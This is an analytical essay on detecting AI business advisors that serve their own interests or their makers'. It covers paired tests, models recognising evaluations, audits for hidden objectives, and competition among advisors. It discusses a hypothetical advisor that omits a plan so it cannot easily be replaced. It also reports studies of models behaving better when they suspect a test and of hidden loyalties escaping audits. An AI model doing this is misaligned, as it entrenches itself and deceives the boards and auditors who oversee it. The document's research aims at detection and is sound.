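The best precedent for catching self-serving conduct through public records comes from executive pay. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. The lower that price, the more the option is worth. Some companies backdated their options, choosing as the grant date a past day when the price had been low.

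The evidence was public for years before anyone interpreted it correctly. In 1997, David Yermack reported that share prices tended to beat the market by more than 2% in the 50 trading days after executives received stock option grants. He concluded that executives were timing their grants to come just before good news.

*On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) examined 5,977 option grants to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. For grants not made on a regular yearly date, the company's shares did about 3% worse than expected in the 30 trading days before the grant and almost 4% better in the 30 trading days after. Executives would have needed remarkable foresight to time their grants this well.

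Lie then separated each return into a part specific to the company and a part that followed from movements in the whole market. The market-wide part was also unusually low before the grants and unusually high after them. A chief executive may well know what the company will announce next week, but is unlikely to know where the market will go. Neither honest timing nor inside knowledge of the company would therefore produce this pattern. Unless executives could predict the market, at least some companies must have chosen the dates with hindsight.

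The method worked much better for the whole group than for any one company. Lie warned that backdating in an individual case is hard, if not impossible, to prove this way. Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common it was from 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005. Without manipulation, shares should do worse after the grant than before it about half the time. If companies manipulate a fraction p of grants, and shares always do better after those, the fraction q of all grants followed by worse returns is ½(1 − p). Rearranging gives

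p = 1 − 2q.

In the data, q was about 43.2%, so p was 13.6%. Heron and Lie estimated that 29.2% of the companies, or about 2,270, had manipulated at least one grant. The research led to a wave of federal investigations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probe Into Stock Options May Widen*. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or come under federal investigation. Even if all 257 had manipulated grants, they would be only about one in nine of the estimated total.

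A reporting rule reduced the manipulation of stock option grants. From 29 August 2002, American executives had to report a grant within two business days, which left little room to choose a favorable grant date in hindsight. Among unscheduled grants priced at the market, the estimated share that were manipulated fell from 23.0% to 10.0%. Under the rule, it was 7.0% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for those reported late.

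### One advisor with many clients

An AI advisor used by many companies could leave a similar pattern, and its choices would be easier to detect than their effect on profits. A loss of 0.2 points a year can take thousands of firm-years to show up. But suppose two developers, X and Y, each sell both an AI advisor and purchasing software. If the advice is neutral and the two groups of clients are alike, X's software should be equally popular in both. If 60% of X's clients choose it and only 40% of Y's clients do, a sample of about 100 clients from each group would reveal the difference four times out of five. Detecting a gap between 51% and 49% equally reliably would take almost 10,000 from each.

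The two groups may not be alike, because companies that already like X's software are more likely to hire X's advisor. Heron and Lie had the same problem when they sorted grants by the company's auditor. For grants made before the reporting rule, their estimates of manipulation ranged from 17.4% among clients of PricewaterhouseCoopers to 24.0% among clients of Arthur Andersen, but they cautioned that the gap might reflect differences between the clients rather than between the auditors.

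If a developer moves thousands of clients to a new model of the advisor on the same day, and their purchases of the developer's software then jump while purchases by its rival's clients do not, the clients' earlier tastes cannot explain the change, though an improvement to the software in the same week could. The jump also would not show what caused the bias, which is a question for direct tests of the advisor.

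A careful advisor might disguise the pattern by sometimes recommending against its own interest. Suppose it takes the self-serving option in seven near-ties out of ten, and an investigator knows that a self-serving advisor would behave this way. An unbiased advisor could easily produce the same result by chance, so the record of a single company would raise the probability of self-serving advice from 1% to only about 2%. Combining the records of 100 such companies would expose the pattern, because the advisor would have taken the self-serving option in 700 near-ties out of 1,000, which an unbiased advisor would practically never do.

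Stock option records were easy to combine because American companies had to publish details of their executives' grants, and commercial databases collected them. No comparable database lists which AI system advised a company, what it recommended or which options it rejected. Each company has its own records, and an audit firm sees the minutes and contracts of many clients, but in confidence. The AI's developer is in the best position to find a pattern across clients, but has the least reason to publish it. It may hold the conversations and sales figures for every client, if its contracts let it keep and analyse them.

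A regulator could ask for something like the two-day report. For each major decision, the company would record which AI system it consulted, which options the system compared, what it forecast for each and what the board chose. The company would have to date the record at once and store it where the advisor could not alter it. It could file the record confidentially, since few companies would publish their rejected plans. Saeri and colleagues note that in most countries, large companies other than the developers of the most advanced AI have no confidential channel for reporting AI risks, beyond existing rules on cybersecurity and other critical incidents.

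## Can tests of the advisor reveal whose ends it serves?

A company's records show what its advisor recommended in situations that weren't set up to test it. A tester can write the options so that the profitable one differs from the one that serves the advisor's own goals.

### Checking advice against known facts

The simplest test compares the advice with what the client already knows. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows that this test can fail badly. In its example, a doctor knows that a risky treatment would help 40% of patients. Treating someone who needs it counts as 1, treating someone who doesn't counts as −1, and not treating counts as 0. The doctor gives an AI a new attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment.

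Suppose everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A truthful AI reports this, the doctor treats the smaller group, and the average payoff is 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This report matches the known total, since two thirds of 60% is 40%. The doctor then treats the 60% who do not need it, and the average payoff is −0.6 per patient.

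Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting the share of cases the AI can influence. Suppose the attribute singles out only 19% of patients. Even if the AI claimed that everyone who needs treatment belonged to the other 81%, fewer than half of that group would need it, so the doctor would not treat them. The AI can mislead the doctor about at most 19% of patients, and the payoff lies between −0.19 and 0.19. In this example, the doctor should give the AI the full attribute if the chance of misalignment is below one third, restrict it to just under a fifth of patients if the chance is between one third and one half, and ignore the AI if the chance is higher.

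The misaligned AI in this model wants to hurt its user, whereas the advisor that markets might overlook is willing to let its client profit. That advisor does much less harm at worst, since it costs shareholders no more than the slack if it avoids notice. But checking facts is also less useful against it, because it doesn't need false figures. It can truthfully tell the wholesaler's board that its own system would return 10.0% a year and a rival's 10.1%, and that forecasts are never that precise. The doctor would eventually notice that the patients were not recovering, but the wholesaler's board would see profits rise as forecast.

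Limiting the share of cases the advisor handles works when every case matters about equally, but the single decision to close the planning department could entrench the advisor. The wholesaler would do better to choose by subject, using the advisor for warehouses and prices but not for choosing AI suppliers or deciding who reviews the advisor's work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports this kind of division, arguing that it can be rational to hand over particular types of problem even to a moderately misaligned agent if it is accurate enough to make up for the misalignment. The boundary may be hard to keep, because a plan for a new warehouse now includes a plan for the software that runs it.

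### The same decision with a different beneficiary

A more promising test gives the advisor the same decision many times and changes only who benefits. For example, the tester might write two plans to automate purchasing, with the same supplier, price and forecast profit. Only one plan would let the company keep its ordering rules in a form that any other supplier could use.

An honest advisor should prefer the plan that keeps the rules, because the ability to switch suppliers is valuable to the company. A model that prefers the other plan is responding to something besides the company's interest. The tester then repeats the test with a rival's system in both plans. If the model has only absorbed the kind of enthusiasm for AI that researchers have measured in present systems, it should make the same choice whoever the supplier is. A model that protects its own position should favour the plan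 without the rules only when its own maker is the supplier. Even that pattern would not show whether the model had a goal of its own or had learned to protect its maker's sales.

How many trials this takes depends on the size of the lean. Suppose that an unbiased advisor would choose each of two equal options half the time, and a biased one chooses the self-serving option with probability p. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% significance level, the tester needs

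n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

| How often the advisor picks the self-serving option | Trials needed | Years for a company with ten such decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 | 19 |
| 55% | about 780 | 78 |
| 51% | about 19,600 | 1,960 |

Few companies choose between nearly equal strategic options even ten times a year, but anyone with access to a copy of the model can ask it 780 questions in an afternoon.

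The questions have to differ, though, because a model may answer the same question the same way almost every time. Getting the same answer to one question 780 times shows only how the model responds in that case. If a tester asked 78 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 780 answers would carry about as much information as 142 independent ones.

Even an unbiased model may not choose each option half the time. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة*, an Arabic report on an Indian experiment with 10 models, reports that the wording of instructions and the order of the options affected some results. The tester should therefore vary the order and compare two versions of each question, one in which the advisor benefits and one in which it doesn't. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% this way takes about 1,565 questions in each version.

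A positive result can also be misleading when self-serving advisors are rare. If 1% of advisors are self-serving, and the test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2.5% of the others, a flagged advisor has only about a 24% chance of being self-serving. A second positive result on fresh questions raises that to about 91%. The test is easy to repeat, so false alarms from chance are manageable, but repeating it doesn't correct for a flaw in the questions.

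The tester can also vary how much less the self-serving plan returns than the alternative. If the model still picks that plan when it returns 0.2 points less, but not when it returns 0.5 points less, the tester can estimate how much profit the model would give up. The tester knows the exact difference in returns because they wrote it into the question, unlike someone reading a company's accounts.

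### Can the model recognise a test?

These tests don't help if the advisor behaves differently when the decision is real. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) mentions the best-known precedent, the software in some Volkswagen diesel cars that detected emissions tests and made the cars run cleanly only during them.

If an AI cannot tell tests from real use, tests can restrain it as well as expose it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works through a simple case in which a company runs 1,000 tests before deployment. The AI must choose one probability of defecting, meaning acting on its own goals, and use it in tests and deployment alike. If defecting in real use is worth 1 to it, complying is worth u, and not reaching deployment is worth 0, its best probability of defecting is

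1 − [1 / (1 − u)] × (1,000 / 1,001),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. When complying is worth nothing to the AI, it defects about once in 1,001 decisions. The tests then catch it with a probability of about 63%, and if it gets through, it still complies 99.9% of the time. When complying is worth more than about a thousandth as much as defecting, the AI does best by never defecting at all.

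An advisor that values its position would gain something from giving honest advice, so by this reasoning tests could keep it honest without ever exposing it. But the model assumes that the company recognises any defection it sees. When two options are nearly tied, a single self-serving choice is not proof of defection. An advisor that picked its preferred option 51% of the time would pass most tests of 1,000 questions, although it would also gain very little from so small a bias.

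The assumption that the AI cannot recognise a test is becoming less realistic. OpenAI has reported that each generation of its models is better at recognising tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more readily notice invented data and inconsistent responses from simulated tools, so a new model may recognise a test that its predecessor did not.

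A model's belief about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in similar real situations and in a safety test of whether they respected warnings they met during a task. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, as Infobae reports. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was for, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore the warnings.

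Those figures are correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Giving it a correct or incorrect purpose shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence.

A newer model may respond to a smaller hint that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt Anthropic's Fable 5.2 into cheating. The model cheated 34% of the time, but 7% when an added line said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. The researcher spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. The added line also told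 the models something about the purpose of the test, as well as that it was a test.

These results point to a difficulty with paired tests of advice. If two plans differ only in how easily the company could replace the advisor, the purpose of the question is fairly obvious. To hide that difference, the tester should also vary other features of the plans, such as delivery dates and staffing, each independently of the rest.

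A company has an advantage here because it owns realistic material. The wholesaler could take real board papers, change a few terms and submit them through the same account that its executives use. Tests that use strategy questions also need fewer simulated tools than tests of software agents, so they contain fewer signs that could reveal the test to the model. The test should include follow-up questions too, because a board that discusses a takeover with its advisor for three weeks may get different advice at the end than at the beginning. In November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

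A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so in what it writes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into English. One copy of the model describes the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs that it suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never wrote this down. The descriptions showed the same signs for 26% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark and for under 1% of real conversations.

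*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that such readings do not establish a belief, because activations that merely register an artificial-sounding prompt would give the same readings. The objection is fair against claims about what Claude thinks, but it gives a tester little reassurance, since a model could behave differently in tests by responding to the artificial tone alone.

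### Audits for hidden objectives

Someone with access to a model's internals or training data can examine those instead of relying on its behaviour in tests. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known flaws of a reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to find it.

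Three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. This is encouraging for developers, who have the data, but discouraging for their customers. It may also overstate what developers could do, because a goal that nobody planted might not leave such clear evidence in the data.

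Anthropic later had automated auditors play a similar game without access to the training data. They identified the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time when they had the tool that turns the model's activations into text, and less than 3% of the time when they had only other tools.

The descriptions are also hard to trust. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a scoring method based on this approach could distinguish a true account of a model's activations from a false one. The true account scored better in all 320 comparisons when the false account described different activations. When the false account was a fluent version of the true one with one to four false claims, the true account scored better in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Training rewards descriptions that distinguish one set of activations from another,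 and a description can do that even if some of its claims are wrong. An auditor who reads that the advisor "wants to be hard to replace" would need other evidence before believing it.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let the tool read several parts of a model at once, which reduced its false claims and improved its results in audits. Training it for longer eventually made it worse at some auditing tasks, so more training alone may not remove the remaining errors.

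Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The behaviours included subtle self-promotion and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any guess was right.

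Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals did less well on average. For the hardest models to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

The investigator reliably found self-promotion through conversation, because the models showed it in ordinary answers. That is mildly reassuring about an advisor that constantly praises its maker, but one that favours itself only when the options are nearly tied would give the investigator much less to notice. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar limit in medical models with planted biases about race, gender and age. Auditors who could see only what a model wrote did much better with models whose written reasoning mentioned the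 bias (a correlation of 0.79 across models). They would not have that clue if an advisor's recommendation discussed only cost.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) suggests that an advisor's answer about whom it serves would be weak evidence, even if the answer were sincere. The researchers altered one part of a model's computation and asked the model what had changed. None of the eight open models they tested, with up to 15 billion parameters, could report the changes reliably. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be better at describing themselves.

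Training can improve such reports. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to make many variants of one model describe their hidden behaviours, which the researchers already knew. They then attached it to variants not used in its training. On the AuditBench models, an investigator with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best method in their comparison. The lead may be narrower, since Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58% for their own best tool.

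Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to a reconstruction of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. When questioned, the model disclosed 16 of its 52 trained behaviours with the add-on and two without it, but its answers never included the objective that connected them. An equivalent audit of the wholesaler's advisor might show that it recommends long contracts and is biased against reviewers, and a board could act on those findings even if the audit didn't explain them.

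The newest figures are higher for some models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's activations to make its answers more honest gave success rates of 83% to 91% on the half of AuditBench that is easier to audit, compared with 42% to 44% for an investigator without the method. These gains may not carry over to the other half, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which helped with easier models often made no difference to harder ones, or made the results worse.

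All these success rates come from models with a planted behaviour, where the researchers know the answer and can pick out the right guess from ten. Someone auditing a real advisor would not know which of the ten guesses was right. A clean result from an audit limited to the advisor's outputs would not rule out a hidden loyalty either. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that narrow hidden loyalties escaped such audits.

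### Who can run which test

A company that buys advice can usually see only the answers, but it can still run the paired test. At an assumed price of $0.50 a question, the two sets of 1,565 questions would cost about $1,600, far less than closing a department. The company can also test the exact setup it uses, including its own instructions and documents, which a developer testing the bare model would miss. It would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

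Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider systematic political bias relatively easy to find with standard tests, and a sophisticated hidden loyalty much harder to find. If an advisor leaned towards its own systems in all kinds of decisions, the lean would resemble the political bias, and a company's paired test would probably detect it. The test could miss a lean that appeared only in rare circumstances the company had not thought to include.

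The developer can do everything the company can, and can also search the training data, read activations and compare tests with real use. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists work on audits before release, on automated auditors and on making test conversations harder to distinguish from real ones. Infobae reports that automated auditors at OpenAI have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. An auditor can recognise those acts from a single case because they are wrong wherever they occur, but it can't recognise a slight preference between two sensible plans that way. The developer also has a conflict of interest if the advice favours its own products.

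An outside auditor lacks that conflict but depends on the developer for access. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial in the summer of 2026 in which two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several serious flaws in how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, but they were not examining whose interests its models serve.

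OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the groups could not independently disclose what it had removed. They expected later reviews to be more open. Similar terms would make an audit of strategic advice less useful to a company choosing an advisor, which would need to know which tests the auditor ran, how large a bias had to be for those tests to detect it, and whether the developer had withheld any results.

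## Would competing advisors correct one another?

A board that cannot audit its AI advisor can still ask a second one. If the two come from rival developers, each may have a reason to expose self-serving advice from the other, so the board could get good advice without trusting either one.

### The competition theorem

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competing advisors can correct one another. In their model, a user who consults several misaligned AIs does nearly as well as she would with an aligned one, if her interests are close to a weighted mixture of theirs.

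To state the condition exactly, score every outcome between 0 and 1 for each party. Let u(a, y) be the user's score if she takes action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the score of AI number i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. The number ε is the gap between her interests and the mixture. No single AI has to be close to her.

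The game has five steps.

1. Each developer fixes how its AI will converse, much as it fixes a model before release.
2. The user learns how each AI converses and plans her questions.
3. Chance sets the facts. The user sees some of them, and the AIs all see the same others.
4. The user and the AIs talk.
5. The user acts, and her action determines everybody's score, including the scores of AIs whose advice she ignored.

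In the version closest to a company choosing a supplier, she evaluates all the AIs and then hires the one that serves her best. An equilibrium is a situation in which no developer could gain by changing only its own AI. The theorem shows that in every equilibrium, she scores at most 2ε less than she would with an aligned AI.

If she scored below this bound, any developer could switch to the advice an aligned AI would give, and she would hire its AI. Her score would then rise by more than 2ε. The mixture follows her score to within ε, so it would rise too. At least one developer would therefore gain by switching, so the situation was not an equilibrium. The same bound holds if she consults all the AIs at once, as long as one aligned AI could have led her to her best decision.

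### Two advisors with known biases

Suppose the wholesaler must buy software from either developer X or developer Y, each of which also sells an AI advisor. X's software is equally likely to be worth $1 million more or $1 million less than Y's, and both advisors know which. X's advisor values a purchase of X's software at $5 million more than it is worth to the wholesaler, a bias of +5. Y's advisor has a bias of −5. Either advisor alone would always recommend its maker's software. Following honest advice would be worth $0.5 million more to the wholesaler, on average, than always buying from the same developer.

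If the board hires X's advisor, Y loses every sale. Y can win the board over with an honest advisor and lose only half the sales. Y might try a slightly less honest advisor, but X could then win the board over with a slightly more honest one, and this competition stops only when the advice is fully honest.

| Biases | Simple average | Can a weighted mixture remove the bias? |
|---|---|---|
| +5 and −5 | 0 | Yes, with weights of 1/2 and 1/2 |
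| +8 and −2 | +3 | Yes, with weights of 1/5 and 4/5 |
| +8 and +2 | +5 | No, at least +2 remains |

If the advisors' biases are +8 and −2, a board that averaged their two valuations would still overvalue X's software by $3 million. Competition would nevertheless produce honest advice, because the theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, and the board does not have to know them.

A second advisor makes no difference when the biases are +8 and +2, because the two advisors share a bias of at least +2. Suppose the board is now choosing between automating purchasing and keeping the planners, again with a difference of $1 million either way, and both advisors overvalue automation. Both recommend it even when it is the worse option. Neither developer would gain by making its advisor more honest, since the board already does what both advisors want.

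### Favour towards a maker and favour towards AI

Current models show signs of both kinds of bias. Finke and Casper found that some companies' models favoured their maker and others did not, while all the models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested erred in AI's favour. Competition would affect these two patterns very differently.

Suppose each advisor overvalues any AI system by 2 and its own maker's system by a further 6. X's advisor then overvalues X's software by 8 and Y's by 2, and Y's advisor does the reverse. An even mixture of their advice overvalues both by 5. The advisors' favour towards their makers no longer affects the choice between X and Y, but half of it, 3, still inflates the value of either system when the board compares it with keeping the planners.

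An example from Collina and colleagues has a similar difficulty. A doctor consults several AIs, each of which prefers one drug company's products. They argue that these preferences cancel because each drug has only one manufacturer. That works if the doctor is only choosing among drugs. If she might also prescribe nothing, the combination of the AIs' preferences is biased towards prescribing something, unless each AI dislikes a rival company's sale as much as it likes a sale by the company it prefers.

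Adding competitors reduces the favour towards makers but not the common preference for AI. With ten developers instead of two, the favour towards makers in an even mixture falls from 3 to 0.6, while the common preference stays at 2, so the mixture overvalues every AI system by 2.6.

### How far the theorem applies to real advisors

Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable mixtures exist. They reworded one prompt 100 times to create 100 AI personas that rated films as an average viewer might, then compared the ratings with real viewers' averages. The best weighted mixture's mean squared error was about 71% lower than the best single persona's. A simple average did worse than the best persona.

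For moral judgements, the best mixture reduced the error by about 52%, but this result is less informative because the "user" in that test was the same language model as the personas, with a different prompt. Any bias built into the model would have counted as the right answer.

The paper also simulates the hiring game with up to six advisors, using small tables of invented scores and one table based on film ratings. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. In most cases, adding a second advisor significantly improved the user's outcome.

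Mixtures close to the user's interests could arise in two ways. Developers may have opposing interests, as X and Y do, or they may all aim at the user's interests and miss in different directions. The second way takes many developers. With A possible actions, Y possible sets of facts and a tolerated failure probability of δ, an even mixture is close enough if the number of independent AIs exceeds

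ln(2AY / δ) / (2ε²).

With four options, ten possible sets of facts, an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 370 AIs. This bound is cautious, so a smaller number might be enough, but few companies could find even 20 advisors whose errors are independent.

The advisors must also respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor always prefers conviction, a defence lawyer always prefers acquittal, and their scores add up to the judge's, so the condition holds exactly. But each plans as though the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only the odds will convict. The defence lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, which is just credible enough to win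 acquittals. The judge's average score is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening.

A board that puts the same question to two AI systems in separate conversations may be in the judge's position. It can create some rivalry by showing each advisor the other's report and asking for criticism. The developers may not respond as the theorem assumes, since they are unlikely to retrain a model just because one wholesaler might prefer a rival's. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users and finds that competition can force developers to reveal full information when each user gets a personalised service.

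The theorem also requires a user who draws the right conclusions from everything she hears. Another version allows her to choose imperfectly, but it relies on her and an AI exchanging estimates until they agree. With four options, its formula requires about 240 trillion exchanges to guarantee with 95% probability that her estimate of each option's value is within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations may converge much sooner, but the proof does not show that they will. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) cautions that broad claims about equilibria with several advisors are delicate.

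### Do different models make different mistakes?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. If equally accurate advisors had errors correlated at 0.78, averaging two of them would reduce the typical error by only about 6%, and averaging any number of them by at most 12%.

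But some of that correlation would appear even among perfect forecasters. The study measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Two people who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will therefore have the same error on every toss. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that a finding of too much agreement depends on what independent answers would look like, and on which models and questions the researchers chose. The salary experiment, which compared matched jobs, is therefore better evidence of shared bias.

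*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that shared training text, similar training methods and similar architectures may explain the correlation. Buying from another developer does not reliably change any of these. The second product may even run on the same underlying model, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the hypothesis that models that share components are more likely to give correlated answers.

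### Investors, regulators and courts with their own advisors

A wider version of the reply about competition is that investors, regulators and judges will also have AI advisors, which will notice when a company goes wrong. On this view, nobody has to organise these checks, because shareholders and directors want to keep their power and so should ask whether a plan would make them lose control.

Having many advisors makes it more likely that someone will recognise a self-serving plan, provided the advisors are independent. If each of 100 investors has a 3% chance of recognising the plan, and their chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If all 100 rely on the same advisor, which recognises the plan either for everyone or for no one, the chance stays at 3%. Each investor may still be right to choose that advisor, because it is the most accurate one available.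 *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan with the same structure, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but can leave society worse off because its failures coincide.

The reply assumes that some of these advisors are at least partly trustworthy. Y's advisor, working for an investor, might point out that the wholesaler depends on X, if only to recommend Y instead. But it would have no such reason to question closing the planning department. A short seller, who profits when a share price falls, would want to hear about that too, and would tell an advisor to look for it.

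It also assumes that the advisors see the relevant facts, and in the theorem every AI sees the same ones. In practice, the wholesaler's advisor may have costed plan C, which keeps 20 planners, while an investor's advisor sees only published accounts that omit it. A more capable model would analyze those accounts better, but it could not recover the forecasts for plan C from them. Regulators and courts can demand internal documents, but they first need a reason to do so.

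Finally, users have to want to object. An investor's perfectly loyal advisor might tell her to keep her shares in the wholesaler, because profits are rising and she plans to sell within a year. Loyalty to her would give the advisor no reason to protect the company's ability to switch suppliers after she sells.

People also ignore good warnings. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, an online comment, compares the situation to climate change, where broad scientific consensus has not led to enough coordinated action. It adds that AI could make change harder by influencing public opinion or creating economic dependence.

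The comparison with climate change is weaker for a single company than for an industry. An activist who expects to profit from exposing one wholesaler can act alone, whereas no country can stop climate change by itself. But if every wholesaler is closing its planning department, one that keeps its planners may lose customers to cheaper rivals, so its directors could believe an accurate warning and still follow the others.

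### Choosing a second opinion

Asking the same model to argue against its own plan is easy and may turn up objections that the first answer left out. But this doesn't change what the model learned in training, so if the model overestimates the returns from AI, its criticism will probably start from the same inflated forecast. A model with a goal of its own might also hold back its best objection.

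A model from another developer is most useful for choosing a supplier. It may also lack a goal or hidden loyalty specific to the first model. In the simulated coffee trade, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the sham sales that GPT-6 Astra proposed. Another developer's model helps much less with deciding whether to automate at all.

Using advisors trained on different data would address their shared preference for AI more directly, but such advisors are hard to buy because the large developers all draw on the public internet. A company can partly make up for this with its own records. If its last six automation projects returned 4% less than forecast on average, the board can lower the next forecast by 4%, whichever model produced it.

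A human consultant brings experience that did not come from a model's training text, unless she uses the same AI system to write her report. She may also work for a firm that sells AI projects, which would bias her in the same direction as the AI advisors.

One way to apply the theorem is to look for someone with the opposite bias. The head of the planning department, who would lose her job, might undervalue both X's and Y's software by 5. Giving her half the weight and the two AI advisors a quarter each would cancel the biases exactly, although she is no more neutral than they are. This would work only if the board let her see the same forecasts as the AI advisors and answer their reports before it voted.

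## If the bias were exposed, would shareholders or courts act?

Suppose an audit proves that the medical supplies wholesaler's advisor served itself. The advisor had costed plan C, which keeps 20 planners and a written set of ordering rules, but left it out of the board paper because that plan would have let the company replace the advisor cheaply. The board adopted plan B and closed the whole department, and profits rose as forecast. Shareholders did nothing before the audit because they didn't know about the omission, and they may not mind it enough to act now.

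Shareholders would have some financial reasons to object. Under plan B, switching to another system would cost the company $23 million, and shareholders would now have more reason to fear that someone will exploit that cost. An advisor that omitted one plan may also omit others, at greater cost to the company. The cheapest response is to keep the system for ordering and get strategic advice from someone else. This protects shareholders from the advisor's next recommendation but leaves plan B in place.

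Shareholders have less reason to reverse plan B if most of the harm falls outside the company. If the system failed in a pandemic and nobody at the wholesaler could place orders without it, the wholesaler would lose some sales, but hospitals would run short of supplies and patients would suffer most.

### Profit and shareholder welfare

Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that an executive works for a company's owners and should run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who gives up profit for a social purpose is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Friedman raised the same objection to shareholders who press a company to serve a cause, since the other shareholders must also pay for it. On this view, a shareholder who worries about the hospitals should spend her own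 dividends on them or campaign for a law.

Friedman's argument doesn't excuse the advisor, because it depends on executives being faithful agents of the owners, and he ruled out deception and fraud. But once the owners know about plan C, his argument gives them no reason to choose it over plan B if plan B earns more.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree that many companies should serve their shareholders, but deny that this always means maximising the share price. Some shareholders pay extra for free-range chicken or an electric car, and they may want their companies to make similar choices. Friedman's division of labour works for charity, because a shareholder can give money away as effectively as a company can. It fails when a company's profit is inseparable from the damage it does. For example, shareholders who worry about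 mass shootings may achieve less by donating Walmart's profits to gun control than by stopping Walmart from selling high-capacity magazines. Similarly, shareholders could not easily use the dividends from plan B to recover what the planners knew.

In their model, a shareholder votes for the less harmful of two plans if

λ × d > extra profit from the more harmful plan.

Here d is the additional damage to other people, and λ is the weight she gives it, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as her company's profit). In their example, one choice earns $150 and causes $60 of damage, while the other earns $100 and causes none. She gives up the extra $50 only if λ is above 5/6.

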